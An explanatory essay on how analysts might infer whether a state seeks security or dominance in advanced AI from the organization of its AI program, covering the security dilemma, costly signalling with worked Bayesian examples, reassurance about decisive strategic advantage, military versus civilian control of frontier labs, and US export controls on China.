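# Reading a state's aims in advanced AI from how its AI program is organized

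## What it means to read aims from the organization of a national AI program

Governments judge what a rival intends partly from its force posture, meaning the size, location, readiness and command of its armed forces. An armored division near a border suggests a different plan from the same division in barracks a thousand kilometers away. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has no equivalent forces to count, but outsiders can observe how a country organizes its AI program, meaning the companies, agencies, computing sites and staff that build and run its most capable systems. They can ask who controls the leading developers, who owns them, what they keep secret, where their computers are and how much of their effort goes to safety. Such a feature becomes an indicator when an analyst uses it as evidence of the state's aims.

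### A guarded site in Texas

Plans call for a data center on 1,384 acres of Fort Bliss, a US Army post in Texas. It should open in 2027 and would need about three gigawatts of power, more than all 460,000 customers of the local electric utility use together. A foreign analyst with satellite images of the post would see a very large computing site behind military gates and have to decide what it is for.

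The site is both a commercial data center and a military one, and no photograph will show how its work is divided between the two. An Army spokesperson described the planned terms in Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers*. Private developers will finance, build and operate the center on a 50-year lease, and may sell spare computing capacity on the open market. Instead of rent, the Army will receive a portion of the computing "to directly support our warfighting needs". One senior Army official mentioned drone swarms, simulations and real-time analysis of operations.

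Soldiers guarding a data center do not prove that it has a military purpose either, because the owner of a purely commercial site now has good reason to want them nearby. In early March 2026, Iranian drones reportedly struck three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Task & Purpose's *Army plans to host new commercial data centers* mentions the strikes as a sign that such buildings have become targets.

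The Army has since widened the offer. Cook (2026) listed nine bases in nine states, in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*, where the Army now invites companies to lease land for 25 years. It wants power plants, preferably with data centers beside them, and will discard proposals for data centers alone. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* that developers must also be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails. The same generators would then supply a commercial tenant and a garrison. An American analyst looking at a guarded computing site in China would have the same difficulty telling whether it served military or commercial purposes, and would probably have fewer spokespeople to ask.

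### Capabilities, intentions and the security dilemma

Analysts can often use satellites and spies to establish a state's capabilities (what it could do) within some margin of error. They cannot observe its intentions (what it means to do) directly, so they infer them from what the state builds and where it puts it.

The standard account of why this inference goes wrong comes from *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978). It analyzes the security dilemma, in which many of the steps that make one state safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. Other governments had to plan for that, whatever Britain wanted. If they armed in response, Britain might take their arming as proof of hostility, and both sides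 could end up in an arms race that neither wanted.

The dilemma eases when the means of defense look different from the means of attack. Forts and fixed guns cannot be used to invade a neighbor, so a state that relies on them shows that it is peaceful, at least for now, and its neighbors can expect some warning if it changes course. Jervis also collected cases in which governments inferred a rival's aims from particular things it built. Transport links alarm neighbors more when they have no commercial value, because only a military purpose would explain them, and so do arms beyond any plausible defensive need. When Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain in January 1939 that Hitler was arming for defense, Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked what the further arms were for.

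Both arguments depend on a baseline, some idea of what a peaceful state would have built. There is no such baseline for AI, because nearly all computing has commercial value and nobody knows how much of it a country with purely commercial aims would buy.

Even weapons are a less reliable guide to a state's aims than they seem. Jervis pointed out that a peaceful state may want offensive arms to retake lost territory or honor a promise to an ally, while an aggressor may want defensive ones. In 1936, for example, the German foreign minister expected new fortifications in the west to keep France out and so change how the countries of Central Europe behaved.

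Misreading a state's aims in AI could be dangerous. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organization RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, discusses a race toward systems that match people at most economically valuable mental work. One contributor, Karl Mueller, examines preventive attack, in which a state sabotages or bombs a rival's AI facilities before the rival pulls ahead. He stresses that leaders decide on such attacks based on what they believe about the technology and the rival, whether or not those beliefs are true.

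### Why AI is harder to read than tanks

AI is a dual-use technology, one with both civilian and military applications, as is almost everything else that armies buy. Dual-use technologies differ in how easily an outsider can tell their civilian use from their military use. This is called dual-use distinguishability, and for AI it is low. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024), a paper written at the AI company OpenAI, attributes this to foundation models, the large general models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. A model that answers customers' questions can also help analyze intelligence, and one that plans a retailer's deliveries can plan an army's, using the same chips and engineers. Adapting a model, called fine-tuning, needs far less data and money than the initial training, so a state can turn a civilian model to military work cheaply and without outsiders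 noticing.

This is also why Hickey puts the civil-military question ahead of Jervis's question about offense and defense. An observer can't sensibly call a data center offensive or defensive without first knowing whether its chips are doing military work.

Hickey then looks for the points at which an outsider might tell the two uses apart, and finds four.

Inputs are the data, algorithms and computing power that go into a model. He rates distinguishability as low for data, very low for algorithms and low to medium for computing power. Large training runs use a great deal of electricity and water and give off heat, which satellites and sensors can detect. That may reveal that someone is training a large model, but not for whom. Fine-tuning data, such as satellite pictures of missile launchers, would reveal more, but a state is unlikely to hand it over.

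As AI improves, a state's aims become harder to infer from what its trained models can do. The more general a model becomes, and the more it knows about sensitive fields, the less its abilities indicate any one use. Long-range planning, for example, is useful to both a military commander and a supermarket chain. States also test military applications covertly, so rivals are unsure what a model can do when a military uses it.

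Aims are easier to read from use cases, which concern the whole system around the model. Hickey rates software as medium and military hardware as high. His example is Aegis, an American missile-defense system that can stop short- and medium-range missiles but does poorly against longer-range ones. By his account, Vladimir Putin accepted its deployment in the Black Sea in 2009 because it posed little obstacle to Russian missiles, which let the United States show that its concern was Iran. The signal worked because the system was narrow. A general-purpose model that can track one class of missile may learn to track another, which would remove the reassurance.

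At deployment, the last point, the answer depends on how far civilian and military systems diverge. Hickey expresses the connection as a ratio, *y*/*x*, where *x* is the percentage improvement in civilian capabilities and *y* is the resulting percentage improvement in military capabilities. When the ratio is close to 1, the two sectors move together and an outsider can hardly separate them. In 2024 he put the ratio low because militaries had barely begun to use these models. That judgment quickly became outdated, since an army now accepts computing power in place of rent.

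These ratings are one author's judgments and aren't based on measurement, but their pattern is plausible, and it makes the analyst's job harder. Distinguishability is highest close to the finished weapon, which states hide, and lowest among the inputs, which include the only thing that is easy to see from orbit.

### Distinguishability and integration

Hickey builds on a framework that the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe published in 2023 and later applied to AI in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues. They describe dual-use technologies by their distinguishability and their integration, or how widely a technology is used across both the armed forces and the civilian economy. When distinguishability is low, outsiders need a close look before they can trust what they see, but when integration is also high, that close look reveals a great deal of other information.

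Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since a plant that enriches fuel can also enrich material for bombs, but the technology is used in few areas. International inspectors can therefore visit a power station without learning much about the country's tanks or aircraft, and states have let them in. Ship technology is used widely, but warships are easy to recognize, so observing them from a distance is often enough. AI is both widely used and hard to sort into military and civilian uses. An inspector would need access to algorithms, training data and patterns of use, which would expose military and commercial secrets far beyond what the inspection was meant to check. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control.

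They think distinguishability can change, though, and the history of rockets supports them. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for its space program and its missile force. The United States would not agree to freeze missile numbers unless it could inspect both programs, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the military missiles sat in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known open sites. Rockets were still dual-use, but American intelligence could now tell the two programs apart, and the United States stopped asking for inspections in that decade's arms talks.

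Vaynman and Volpe would like states to do something similar for AI deliberately, for example by giving military systems distinct hardware or safety protocols. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, argues that how clearly outsiders can read a state depends on the technology and also on the state's hold over private firms and the closeness of its civilian and defense industries. If so, the organization of a program could give outsiders information that its models and chips do not.

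### The range of possible aims

States' aims range from security-seeking to dominance-seeking. A security-seeking state wants safety and prosperity and would not use an AI lead to subjugate others, while a dominance-seeking state would use one to coerce or subjugate rivals. The most a dominance-seeking state could hope to gain is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep that position.

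Real programs probably often fall somewhere in between. A state may want ordinary military advantages, such as quicker intelligence analysis or better supply planning, for wars it would prefer not to fight. The uses the US Army has named for its data centers fit this description, and many states with no wish to rule others want the same things.

Or a state may want insurance against falling behind. It would prefer that nobody raced, but it expects a rival to do so. An observer will struggle to tell this aim from ambition, because frightened and ambitious states both hurry. The rival sees the hurry and speeds up its own program for protection, which recreates the security dilemma.

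Aims also differ within a government and change over time. Jervis noted that leaders cannot bind their successors, so even a correct reading can become outdated. A 50-year lease at Fort Bliss would span a dozen presidential terms.

### How advanced, and what for

How advanced a national AI program is and what it is for are separate questions, though much commentary confuses them. Chip counts, power supply and test scores are evidence of how advanced a program is, but they reveal little about its purpose. The United States would want three gigawatts at Fort Bliss whether it sought security or dominance, so the figure should barely change an analyst's view of American aims. An observation is evidence about aims only if it is more probable under one aim than under the other (the likelihood ratio expresses by how much). The strongest evidence is a costly signal, an action that would require too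 great a sacrifice from a state with the opposite intent.

A state's capabilities are easy to confuse with its aims, because a capable rival is more dangerous than a weak one whatever it wants. A jump in a rival's capabilities is a sound reason to prepare for worse, but it is weak evidence that the rival has become more hostile. It can also be a mistake to infer modest aims from a mediocre program, since the state may have sweeping ambitions for it.

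Five families of indicators might say something about purpose:

- Control of the frontier labs, the organizations that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, might reveal whose needs come first, the armed forces' or the market's.
- State ownership, or the merger of several labs into one national project, might reveal that leaders want a command over the technology that contracts do not give them.
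- Secrecy, and official talk of AI as a matter of national survival, might reveal how much leaders think is at stake and what they do not want rivals to learn.
- The siting and protection of data centers might reveal which users the state has in mind and whether it expects an attack. Mueller adds that a state cannot fully protect its sites and also leave them exposed to reassure a rival.
- The share of effort that goes to safety might reveal whether leaders will accept delay to avoid an accident, or put winning first.

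Indicators from different families can conflict at a single site. The Fort Bliss site will have private owners and publicly stated terms, as a commercial project would, but it will also stand on Army land and provide computing for war as rent.

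## When an observation counts as evidence of aims

Robert Jervis's *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) examines how governments form beliefs about one another. According to CESRAN's tribute, *The Perceptions of Robert Jervis*, he said the book was driven by the question "why should we believe anything?" The same question applies to a national AI program, because the government that organizes it usually knows that rivals are watching.

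### Signals and indices

Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A signal is something a government says or does so that others will read it, such as a speech, a treaty offer or a published set of AI principles. Honest and dishonest governments can usually both send signals. An index is a feature or behavior that observers believe is tied to the aim, so that a state with a different aim would struggle to show it. The profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* describes signals as easy to send, and indices as hard to fake because they require too much sacrifice or are too integral to the actor.

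The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 produced both. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba, which Jervis thought could have been a bluff. Days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, decided to write a letter proposing a peaceful settlement after receiving a military intelligence report that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, counts the report among three key pieces of intelligence behind that decision, along with a higher alert level for US forces and a journalist's leak that Washington was about to intervene in Cuba. A government has little reason to ready its hospitals unless it thinks it may have to fight, and Khrushchev learned of the order from his intelligence service rather than from a speech.

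An index can stop being evidence of an aim, however. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, treats everything an AI developer visibly does as a possible signal, and warns that signals lose their meaning once people can earn a reward by showing them without having the quality they are supposed to indicate. For example, when British colonial authorities offered a bounty for dead cobras, people began to breed cobras. Rosenstock is concerned mostly with companies, but governments can respond to rewards in the same way. If rivals took the presence of foreign researchers in a country's labs as proof of peaceful aims, a government with other aims would have a reason to invite some.

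### Updating the odds

An observation does not have to be impossible to fake to count as evidence. How far an analyst should shift follows from Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Here the prior odds are the analyst's odds, before the observation, that the state is security-seeking rather than dominance-seeking. The posterior odds are the same odds after the observation. Odds of 1 to 1 mean a probability of 50%, and odds of 8 to 1 mean a probability of 8/9, or about 89%.

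Suppose 80% of security-seeking states let foreign scientists work inside their leading labs, but only 10% of dominance-seeking states do. These figures, like those in the other worked examples below, are illustrative. If a state allows this, the likelihood ratio is 80/10, or 8, so an analyst who began at even odds should now be 89% confident that the state is security-seeking.

Suppose half of the 90% of dominance-seeking states that lack the feature fake it, by opening a showpiece lab to foreigners while doing the sensitive work elsewhere. Together with the 10% that had the feature anyway, 55% of dominance-seeking states now show it. The likelihood ratio falls to 80/55, or about 1.45, and a 50% prior rises to only 59%. The same foreign scientists in the same lab are now much weaker evidence, because so many dominance-seeking states would have them too.

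To estimate how many states could fake the feature, the analyst has to work out what a state would have to give up to do so, because observing the lab won't show this. With these figures, if 78% of the dominance-seeking states that lack the feature faked it, the ratio would drop to 1 and the feature would be worthless as evidence. If all of them faked it, a state with the feature would look slightly more suspicious than one without it, since a fifth of the honest states don't have it.

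When a reassuring feature is easy to copy, its absence is still more informative than its presence. Suppose an analyst starts at even odds that a state seeks security rather than dominance, then finds no foreign scientists in its program. If no state fakes the feature, 20% of security-seeking states and 90% of dominance-seeking states lack it, so the analyst should lower the probability that the state seeks security to 18%. If half of the dominance-seeking states that would otherwise lack the feature can fake it, the comparison is 20% against 45%, and the probability should drop to 31%.

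Faking also preserves old disagreements. If two analysts start out 20% and 80% confident that a state is security-seeking, observing a feature that nobody can fake raises their confidence to 67% and 97%, so both now think the state is probably security-seeking. If half of the dominance-seeking states that lack the feature can fake it, observing it raises their confidence only to 27% and 85%, and they will probably continue to disagree.

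The rule also covers alarming features, but states sometimes exaggerate their hostility. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) contrasts reassurance, in which a state tries to look compatible with its rival, with bargaining, in which it tries to look ready to fight so that the rival will concede more. By Yoder's account, China used to play down the urgency of its claims to Taiwan and the South China Sea, but now openly stresses its willingness to fight over them to win concessions. An analyst who sees a menacing feature should therefore ask whether the government wanted outsiders to see it.

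### The separating condition

Game theorists say that a signal separates two kinds of state when only one kind finds it worth sending. For a reassuring signal, this requires that a security-seeking state gain more from its rivals' trust than it loses by sending the signal, and that a dominance-seeking state lose more than it gains.

If trust is worth 10 units to either kind of state, both will send a signal that requires sacrificing 4 units, and neither will send one that requires sacrificing 12. A signal that requires a sacrifice of 4 from the security seeker and 15 from the dominance seeker separates them, because only the security seeker will send it. If the sacrifice is the same for both, the signal can separate them only if the security seeker values trust more. For a sacrifice of 7, for instance, trust must be worth more than 7 to the security seeker and less than 7 to the dominance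 seeker.

A sacrifice is therefore not automatically convincing. Yoder points out that a credible signal need not harm an honest sender, and he objects that the best-known signals of reassurance harm honest and dishonest senders alike. A state that cuts its forces or gives up an efficient weapon becomes more vulnerable to everybody, including third parties with no stake in the bargain. Many peaceful states will hold back for this reason, which lowers the likelihood ratio because fewer of them send the signal. If only 20% of security-seeking states admitted foreign scientists, against 10% of dominance-seeking ones, the ratio would be 2, and a 50% probability that a state seeks security would rise only to 67%.

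### Four kinds of cost

Quek sorts costly signals into four mechanisms by whether the state incurs the cost now or later, and whether the amount depends on what it does afterwards. The political scientist James Fearon described sunk costs and tying hands in 1997, and Quek added installment costs and reducible costs. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied all four to AI and is the source of the examples in this table.

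| Mechanism | When the state pays | Does its later conduct change the bill? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building large facilities to test AI systems |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | Publicly committing to test and evaluate AI models |
| Installment costs | Later, often in a stream | No | Keeping continuous account of how data centers use AI chips |
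| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, it recovers some of the cost if it keeps its word | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

A pure sunk cost is like burning money, since the state can't recover it, whatever it does later. Real cases are seldom that pure. Mobilizing troops is a textbook example, but it also makes victory more likely. Similarly, a dominance-seeking state might build the testing facilities in the table anyway, because it needs to know whether its AI systems work.

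A government ties its hands by making a promise that it would be penalized for breaking, usually through the anger of voters or allies. If it means to keep the promise, it expects never to face that penalty. In Yoder's view, the weakness is that the public may not mind when its leaders break a promise to a rival. In the experiments he reviews, people punished leaders less for broken assurances than for empty threats, or did not punish broken assurances at all.

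Quek illustrates installment costs with an American nuclear base abroad. Building the base is a sunk cost, while guarding and staffing it costs money every year, roughly $260 million by his estimate for a base in a NATO country. An AI equivalent would be a chip-accounting system that the state has to keep running. Because the state could stop running it, rivals may discount the promise in advance. But they would probably notice if the state stopped, which would give them a warning that a one-time payment could not.

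Reducible costs need the most care, because Quek devised the category mainly with threats in mind. A government that builds bomb shelters pays at once and recovers part of the cost if war comes, since fewer of its people die. Shelters therefore suggest a readiness to fight, and the American general Carl Spaatz thought Soviet shelter-building could be one of the most significant indicators of Soviet intentions. A reducible cost can reassure other states only if the government recovers it by *not* attacking. CSET's example of interpretable models does not quite meet this condition, because a government planning conquest would also benefit from understanding its own models and so recover its investment.

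Quek also tested which kinds of cost people find convincing. In survey experiments, 1,707 American adults read that one country had threatened war over territory. They were told which of the four mechanisms applied and whether the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry out its threat. With sunk costs, the average rating was 3.42 at no cost, 2.99 at low cost and 4.27 at high cost. Tying hands produced a similar pattern, in which only the high cost raised the rating, and installment costs had a weaker effect. The rating rose at every step only with reducible costs, from 3.11 to 4.04 to 4.95.

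The participants were members of the public judging threats in an imaginary dispute, and they might judge reassurances about AI differently. The results are also about what people believe, which is not always what the evidence supports. Still, they suggest that a government may get no credit for a half-hearted gesture.

### Why sunk costs fail when the prize is dominance

Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. They worry that a frightened rival would start a preventive war. They leave other countries to future research, but their logic applies to any state that leads in advanced AI.

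They adapt a model of Fearon's in which a state is on its way to a decisive advantage. It may be restrained or aggressive, and its rival doesn't know which. The state sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to attack now. If the rival waits, the state gains the advantage and decides whether to use it.

In a simple example, a preventive war would leave the state 10 units worse off, and dominating the rival would be worth 50 to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained state will give up at most 10 for a signal that prevents the war, because beyond that it would rather fight. The aggressive state will give up as much as 60, because the signal spares it the war and lets it gain 50 later. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the aggressive state from signaling would therefore also deter the restrained one.

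The result does not depend on the figure of 50. As long as domination is worth anything to the aggressive state, it has more to gain from its rival's trust than the restrained state does, so it will outbid the restrained state. The side willing to sacrifice more is therefore the aggressive one, contrary to the usual intuition that that side must be sincere. Installment costs fail in the same way because a state bears them whatever it does.

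Beyond the absence of war, trust might bring decades of trade and shared research, which an aggressor would lose as soon as it attacked. If these were worth more than 50, even an aggressive state would rather keep its word. Patell and Guest allow for something like this when they contrast a country that rules as a tyrant with one that prospers by outgrowing and out-innovating its rivals. They doubt that the difference between the two outcomes is large enough to make a promise credible by itself, and this difference helps less the more decisive one expects the advantage to be.

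Penalties that fall only on an aggressor do better in the model. If the penalty for breaking a promise is 50 or more, an aggressive state will make the promise and keep it, because breaking it is no longer worthwhile. Both kinds of state make the promise, so the rival is safer but has learned nothing about the state's aims. Patell and Guest do find a case in which such a penalty would separate the two, but it involves a rather unusual state. The penalty has to be at least 60, and the aggressive state has to be so afraid of leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because the rival might catch up, that it would rather fight early.

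An analyst has to separate evidence about a state's aims from evidence about its constraints, because a government may be unable to act on ambitions it still has.

### Growing power and changing aims

So far the penalties have kept their value. Patell and Guest think advanced AI would erode them for two reasons, the power-shift problem and the type-shift problem.

The power-shift problem is that a signal sent today has to remain credible even if the sender becomes far stronger. A state may behave well now because others can punish it, which is poor evidence of how it will behave when they can't. A sum that looks enormous today might seem trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed. Damage to its reputation would matter less if it no longer needed other countries' cooperation.

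Yoder finds the same difficulty whenever power is shifting. In the early 2000s, China showed little sign of wanting to overturn the international order. Some American observers noted that even a hostile China would have behaved that way, because cooperation let it grow without provoking its rivals. The likelihood ratio in the odds rule was therefore close to 1. A state can also mistake compatible aims for hostile ones. In the late 19th century, Britain had trouble telling whether a rising, protectionist United States shared its preference for an open world economy. American tariffs could have meant hostility to that order, or only a willingness to let Britain pay for it. The two countries' broader goals turned out to be largely compatible.

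The type-shift problem extends Jervis's point about successors: even the same leaders may want more once they can have it. Patell and Guest express the rival's choice as a simple inequality. It will refrain from attacking only if

*p* ≤ *c*/*V*

where *p* is the probability that a restrained state turns aggressive before it gains its advantage, *c* is the cost of a preventive war to the rival, and *V* is the rival's loss if the state dominates it. If domination would be ten times as bad as the war, the rival holds back only while it thinks the chance of such a change is 10% or less. Patell and Guest suggest that regular diplomacy helps a little here, since repeated contact provides fresh evidence that a state's aims have not moved.

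### How much reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest leave open the possibility that reassurance can work. The bleak results depend on the assumption that the rival is certain the leading state will gain a decisive advantage. A real government would be unsure whether such an advantage is technically possible, whether the leading state is on track to get it, and whether that state would want to use it. It might also expect the advantage to be temporary. The leading state therefore only needs to keep the rival's fear below the level at which war looks like the better option, which doesn't require proving its good intentions.

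Combining the numbers from the last two examples shows how little this might take. Suppose the rival attacks if it sees more than a 10% chance of domination. It thinks there is a 40% chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if so, a 50% chance that the leading state will get it first, so the chance that the state gets one first is 20%. It is also 55% confident that the state is dominance-seeking. That puts the chance of domination at 20% × 55%, or 11%, so it attacks. Now suppose it first sees the foreign scientists in the labs, which it knows many hostile states would fake. Even with a likelihood ratio of only 1.45, its confidence that the state is dominance-seeking falls from 55% to 46%. The chance of domination drops to about 9%, so it waits.

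The example shows why a weak indicator can be worth having, although no government decides on war to the nearest percentage point, and modest bad news would erase a margin this thin. Several weak indicators could be more useful, provided that a single deception would not produce them all. The changes to American institutions that Patell and Guest propose, such as stronger congressional control over the use of force, are meant to work cumulatively.

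The observer can also improve the evidence by reducing what a state gains from deception. Yoder mentions a policy of limited containment that applies whatever the rising state does. A hostile state then has less reason to pretend, because it will meet some opposition anyway, but an honest state also gains less from its honesty. Alternatively, the observer can withdraw from a region and see what the rising state does without the old constraint. That could be very informative, but it gives a dominance-seeking state a real opportunity.

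### What makes a feature hard to fake

Rosenstock uses two animals to illustrate how signals differ. When a Thomson's gazelle sees a predator, it may leap high into the air, which shows that it would be hard to catch. A slow gazelle can't do this convincingly, because the leap requires the agility it signals. Poisonous frogs signal their poison with bright colors, but some harmless frogs have the colors too, since a frog doesn't need to be poisonous to be brightly colored.

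Patell and Guest's result implies the same idea about a state's aims. The aggressive state in the example would give up 60 to gain its rival's trust because it expected a prize of 50 at the end. If gaining trust requires a larger sacrifice, the restrained state drops out first. A feature that reduces the prize would distinguish the two, because an aggressive state would lose what it most wanted, while a restrained state, which never wanted it, would lose much less. The aggressive state's loss is the plan itself, so it grows with the prize, and a shift in power doesn't automatically make it trivial.

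A feature of a national AI program is therefore hard to fake when it would obstruct an aggressive plan. Jervis's forts pass this test, and so did the American missile defense that could do little against longer-range Russian missiles. The showpiece lab fails it, because a state could show foreign scientists everything there and still carry out an aggressive plan at another site.

One of Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas, that a state could keep a large share of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, would come closer to passing. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the state attacked anyone. They consider this a reducible cost, since a restrained state would go on using its chips. How much the arrangement would obstruct an attack would depend on how much of the state's computing power was abroad, and on whether the state could recapture the chips before the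 host acted.

Taken to its limit, the idea becomes what they call a foreclosure guarantee, a step that makes domination impossible. One example would be building AI systems that lack the abilities needed for domination or that refuse to help anyone attempt it. Rivals who were certain of the guarantee would no longer need to fear domination, but they could hardly be certain. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and rivals would have to check the systems they knew about and also rule out secret ones. Ordinary scientific research with AI might also yield new weapons, and a constrained system might help build an unconstrained successor.

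A feature that hinders aggression today isn't enough evidence of a state's aims. An analyst also has to ask how quickly the state could remove it, and whether the state could carry out the same plan elsewhere without outsiders noticing.

Few states will pass such a test, and most of those that fail may be harmless, because features that obstruct an attack often weaken defense too. Suppose that only 20% of security-seeking states adopt such a feature, and 2% of dominance-seeking states do. The feature is then 10 times as common among security-seeking states. If an analyst starts with a 50% probability that a state seeks security, finding the feature raises it to 91%, while finding it missing lowers it only to 45%.

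## Military or civilian control of frontier labs

Civilian control of a frontier lab could be one of the features that are hard to fake. If people outside the chain of command can refuse to help attack another country, they can obstruct an aggressive plan. Outsiders have difficulty establishing whether these people can refuse, partly because "military control" is used for four different things. The armed forces may pay for a lab, buy from it, decide what its models may do, or direct its research.

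### Four meanings of military control

Governments paid for the first nuclear reactors and spy satellites, and so decided what engineers built. Commercial industry, by contrast, pays for most AI work and aims it at civilian uses, according to Bowne (2023) in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*. An outsider can check this fairly easily when a lab sells shares to the public. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

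Procurement is often visible too, since many armies publish notices of their unclassified contracts, but it is weak evidence of a state's aims. Armies buy trucks and telephones from companies they do not run, and a state that wanted only to defend itself would still want good software.

Authority over use is the power to decide what a model may do for the armed forces. It depends on the contract, on what the developer has trained the model to refuse, and on who holds the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that a government with its own copy of the weights controls the capability on its own terms because no vendor can withdraw it. Outsiders seldom learn these details unless a dispute over the contract reaches court.

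Command of research, the power to decide what a lab builds next, is the hardest form of control to observe. It may come from a secret budget or from a few officers whose advice the director always takes.

For most weapons, command of research would be the best evidence of a state's aims, because companies don't develop weapons such as nerve gas for consumers. But an army can cheaply adapt a commercial frontier AI model, so an aggressive state could leave the labs' research alone as long as it could use the results as it liked. Authority over use is therefore the most important of the four for reading a state's aims in AI. Even so, one lab's refusal would hinder an aggressor only if the aggressor could not use another lab, a freely downloadable model or its own copy of the lab's model.

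### Kot's indicators

Kot turns the idea that a program's organization matters into a list of things an observer can check. He uses Hickey's four points for the technology itself and adds indicators for the company that owns it and the country where the company operates.

| Level | Relationship | What an observer would check |
|---|---|---|
| Company | With the military | Share of revenue from defense customers; joint projects and research groups with military-linked institutions; executives and directors with military careers; shareholders tied to the armed forces |
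| Company | With the state | Ownership; party organizations inside the company; official influence over board appointments; special shares with veto rights; subsidies and cheap loans; executives with government careers |
| Country | Between civilian and defense industries | A national strategy and a body to coordinate it; rules that help the military adopt civilian technology; military technology and firms that move into civilian markets |
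| Country | Between state and business | Extent of state planning and state capital in high technology; official influence over corporate decisions; legal duties on firms to serve state goals; agencies' power to interfere in deals |

Kot distinguishes ties to the military from ties to the state because a company can have one without the other. A state-owned company may make only civilian goods, while a private contractor may make only weapons. Close military ties make civilian technology more likely to reach the military in the ordinary course of business, whereas close state ties make it more likely that officials could order the transfer.

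The country indicators matter when concealment looks common. If a government blacklists one company, its owners can set up another under a new name, and foreign officials may not notice for a long time. After enough such cases, the officials stop distinguishing between companies and treat the whole country as suspect.

Civil-military integration, the degree to which civilian and defense industries share technology, staff and facilities, has no agreed measure. Kot based his indicators partly on the same Chinese history he then used to test his theory, so the test is not fully independent. His indicators also all concern whether an army could draw on a lab's work. A state might arrange that for conquest, for defense, or because buying from civilian companies is cheaper.

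### The export-control record

Kot tested the framework by tracing US controls on technology exports to China, mainly those since the 1990s. If he is right, the controls should tighten when American officials think that China's civilian and defense industries are merging, or that its companies must serve the state.

During the Korean War the United States imposed a total trade embargo on China, assuming that any Chinese gain from trade would eventually help the army. In the 1990s, Chinese reformers gave company managers more freedom and let private business grow. American officials came to believe they could tell civilian buyers from military ones, and wrote that distinction into export rules. From 1996, a Chinese civilian buyer could import a computer capable of up to 7,000 million theoretical operations per second without a license, while the limit for a military buyer was 2,000 million.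 The rules remained generous to civilian buyers for a long time. In 2020 about $22.6 billion of US exports to China involved controlled dual-use technology, and 97.9% of those exports needed no license.

Controls tightened under Xi Jinping, who strengthened the Communist Party's hold over private companies and made merging civilian and military technology a national strategy. Kot measured the change with the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that American exporters may not freely supply. By April 2025 it had 1,065 Chinese entries, almost as many as Russia's 1,083, although Russia was fighting a major war and China was not. The United Arab Emirates was third with 185.

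He also used a language model to sort the Chinese entries by the government's stated reason, then checked the doubtful cases by hand. Between May 2019 and March 2025, entries for supplying the Chinese military rose from 132 to 712, making up 66% of the additions. Entries for human rights abuses rose from none to 76. In October 2022 Washington went further and restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to all buyers in China.

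General hostility could explain the same record. If Americans came to see China as a threat for other reasons, they would tighten controls and also become readier to assume that the military was behind Chinese companies. To test this, Kot proposes comparing two periods in which the United States felt equally threatened but found Chinese companies easier to classify in one than in the other. If controls were looser when companies were easier to classify, the indicators would matter in their own right. He has not carried out the comparison, and he doubts that two such periods exist.

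His history contains a partial substitute. After the Tiananmen killings of 1989 and the Soviet collapse, American suspicion of China's military grew, yet Washington kept loosening dual-use controls while Chinese companies seemed to be gaining independence, as his theory predicts. But foreign competitors were ready to make any sale that American companies refused, so commercial pressure could have produced the same result. The 1980s are evidence against the theory. China's economy was still heavily state-run, but the United States sold it torpedoes and artillery radar anyway, because both countries opposed the Soviet Union and Washington had little reason to care who the end user was.

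The stated reasons for adding an organization to the Entity List are not always the real ones. When officials listed the telecommunications company Huawei in 2019, they cited violations of sanctions on Iran, but Kot thinks pressure for trade concessions also played a part.

He studied one rivalry from one side, so his findings may not describe how Beijing reads American companies. He also tested only what American officials believed, which is a larger limitation for an analyst of aims. He treats the blurring of civilian and military uses as a matter of perception, and thinks Americans misjudged it in the 1990s because they expected China to become a liberal market economy. Even a perfect match between Chinese reforms and US controls would not show that the reforms revealed an intention to dominate anyone.

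### The United States by the same measures

In mid-2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to prototype AI systems for national security work. The four contracts' combined maximum value is about 1% of what Anthropic alone raised from its share sale the following year. The contracts are good evidence that the military buys from the labs, but they do not show that it keeps them in business or who chooses their research.

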